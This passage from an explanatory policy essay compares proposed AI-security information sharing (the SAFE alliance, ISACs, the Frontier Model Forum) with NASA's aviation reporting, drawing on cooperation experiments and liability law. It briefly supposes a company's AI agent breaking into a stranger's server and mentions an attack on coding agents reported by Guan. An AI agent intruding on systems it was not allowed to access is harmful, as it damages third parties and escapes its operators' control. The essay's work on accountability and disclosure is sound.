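| Who reports | Individuals, such as pilots and air traffic controllers | Mostly companies |
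| Who receives reports | NASA, which has no power to punish | SAFE's analysts, with government agencies as observers |
| Names | NASA returns the name and removes identifying details | The first report is confidential, and a public one may follow |
| Protection | The FAA waives most penalties for honest mistakes | None |
| Accidents and crimes | No protection | Members must report unauthorised access and breaches |

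SAFE expects further reports after 30 and 90 days, so it needs to know who sent the first one and can't return the sender's identification strip after one telephone call. The draft also makes the agencies "non-controlling observers", which could make companies cautious unless SAFE keeps raw reports from the agencies.

The bigger difference is what reporters have to lose. A pilot mainly fears losing a licence, which the FAA can promise not to take, while a company mainly fears lawsuits and lost customers, which no single agency can promise to prevent. A private alliance can't grant immunity either. Its members could agree not to sue one another over what they learn from reports, but that wouldn't bind their customers.

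The alliance answers that security teams already share threat intelligence without special protection. "We see people wanting to get on board. They want to share," Julien Soriano of NVIDIA told Axios. The limited evidence from the lapses supports this for ordinary threat intelligence, but that intelligence is mostly about someone else's wrongdoing. A company that reports that its own agent broke into a stranger's server is admitting its own wrongdoing, and the habit of sharing hackers' addresses is weak evidence that companies will do that.

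Legal protection isn't sufficient either, since most AIS participants contributed nothing in 2018, with the Act fully in force.

Lawmakers could borrow a compromise from aviation, where NASA's reporting system protects people who report honest mistakes but not those involved in accidents or crimes. SAFE's near misses resemble the mistakes, while its reports of actual intrusions are closer to the accidents. Lawmakers could therefore give near misses strong protection without excusing a company whose agent had caused real harm. This would give up few chances to hold companies accountable, because a near miss has no victim and would probably stay unknown if the company didn't report it. In November, the White House's AI task force discussed how to let infrastructure operators report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences, but EconoTimes describes no new protection resulting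 from the discussion.

### What builds trust

People who run sharing groups tend to recommend few members, personal contact, stable membership and a neutral host. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others, and much of it comes from laboratory games rather than from security.

Good experimental evidence supports stable membership. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2000) gave students in groups of four tokens to keep or contribute to a common fund. Everyone gained if all contributed, but each student did better by keeping the tokens, as in the reporting game. Students contributed an average of 38% of their tokens in groups that stayed the same for ten rounds, and 19% when the experimenters reshuffled the groups after each round.

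The experimenters then let students spend their own money to reduce the earnings of others in the group. Contributions rose to 85% in the stable groups and 58% in the reshuffled ones. Students could see exactly what each member had contributed, but ISAC members can't see the attacks that others hide, so the result is encouraging only for groups that can tell when a member is withholding information.

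Personal contact also helps. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 results from experiments of this kind and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation, a large effect. Face-to-face discussion had a much bigger effect (1.21) than written messages (0.46). A mailing list is a poor substitute for a meeting, and a company that sends a different person to each meeting probably loses some of the benefit.

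Cooperation is a weaker reason to keep groups small, because Balliet found that communication helped more in larger groups than in smaller ones. But each extra recipient adds a chance of a leak, and members of a small group can more easily notice when one of them falls silent.

There is less evidence from security staff. Tamjidyamcholo and colleagues (2013) surveyed members of online communities of security professionals and found that members who trusted the others, and expected help in return, were more willing to share. A common professional language made no difference. The survey measured intentions at one point in time, and trust may be as much a result of past sharing as a cause of it.

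The best evidence for a neutral host is NASA's history, which is only one case. Pilots had a motive to distrust a regulator, and AI companies have a similar motive to distrust a body run by a rival or a security vendor. SAFE's lack of an independent host is therefore a weakness.

The Frontier Model Forum has most of these features: few members, a stable list and a host that sells nothing. Agent operators have no equivalent. Banks or hospitals that use the same model could set up a small group inside their existing ISAC, with the same people attending each time, and share its findings with the wider membership with names removed.

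### What private exchange can hide

The conditions that make companies comfortable sharing with each other also keep information from the public. Information that companies share with the government under the 2015 Act is exempt from public records requests. The Act doesn't require a company to warn anyone, including its customers, when it learns from a rival that its own agent is vulnerable. The Frontier Model Forum's exchanges are also private.

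Three companies accepted Guan's reports about their coding agents. If they had belonged to a group that discussed the attack privately, they might have fixed their agents sooner. But users of older versions would still have heard nothing, and the companies could have excused their silent fixes by telling themselves that they had shared the information responsibly within the group.

Supporters of confidential sharing can reply that if every report to an ISAC became public, companies would report less, and rivals and customers would often learn nothing. This is a good reply for near misses and for attacks that a company has stopped, but it is weaker for flaws that outsiders find, because they can publish them anyway.

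The Act also doesn't override laws that require companies to report incidents, and it preserves protections for whistle-blowers. A company selling in the EU must still tell users about a flaw that attackers are exploiting. But these rules have large gaps, as the Hugging Face case showed in California.

Aviation protects the identities of people who report mistakes but publishes the lessons. Anyone can search NASA's database of these reports, and when an aircraft crashes, a separate agency investigates and publishes its findings, including the airline's name. AI has no such investigator, which makes it more important that private groups publish something.

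A sharing group could answer most of the objection with two rules. A member that learns of a flaw in its own product would have to publish an advisory by a fixed date if customers need to install, change or check anything. The group would also publish a yearly count of reports by class of attack, with the number that led to a fix. Neither rule would reveal who reported what or give attackers a method. Without at least the yearly count, customers would have to trust the group without evidence.
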